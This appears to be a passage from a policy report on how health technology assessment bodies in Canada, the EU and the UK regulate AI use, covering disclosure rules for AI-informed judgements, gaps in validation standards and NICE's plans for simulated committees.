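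Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes and adds ethical principles such as inclusiveness and equity. In July 2026 the agency published more specific guidance on using AI to extract data from health records. According to Smart & Biggar's *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*, AI should not yet replace established methods that can produce reliable results.

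The European Union's rules come closest to dealing with judgements. Its HTA Coordination Group has adopted principles on AI use in the dossiers that companies submit for joint clinical assessments, which are shared reviews of the clinical evidence on a treatment. According to McCool's *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment*, companies must identify any output or judgement that AI generated or informed. They must also report the tool's name, version, date, developer and purpose, and provide their prompts if asked. The principles cover only companies' dossiers, but an agency could sensibly apply the same requirements to an AI system that advises its own committee.

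These rules set few firm standards. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) in Health Technology Assessment*, a review of nine HTA bodies and related frameworks, found no minimum level of validation for particular tasks and no shared criteria for accepting AI-assisted work. An agency would have to set its own standards if it wanted to require 60 repeat runs or limit how far a system's implied weight could differ from the authorised one.

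NICE may soon need guidance on how AI should lay out trade-offs. It has begun testing AI in guideline development and aims to halve the staff time that each piece of guidance takes by 2030, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, February 2026) lists "committee simulation modelling" among possible future uses, as an example of AI that can represent several perspectives. A simulated committee would have to weigh severity and deprivation, and NICE's position statement does not cover where the weights should come from.
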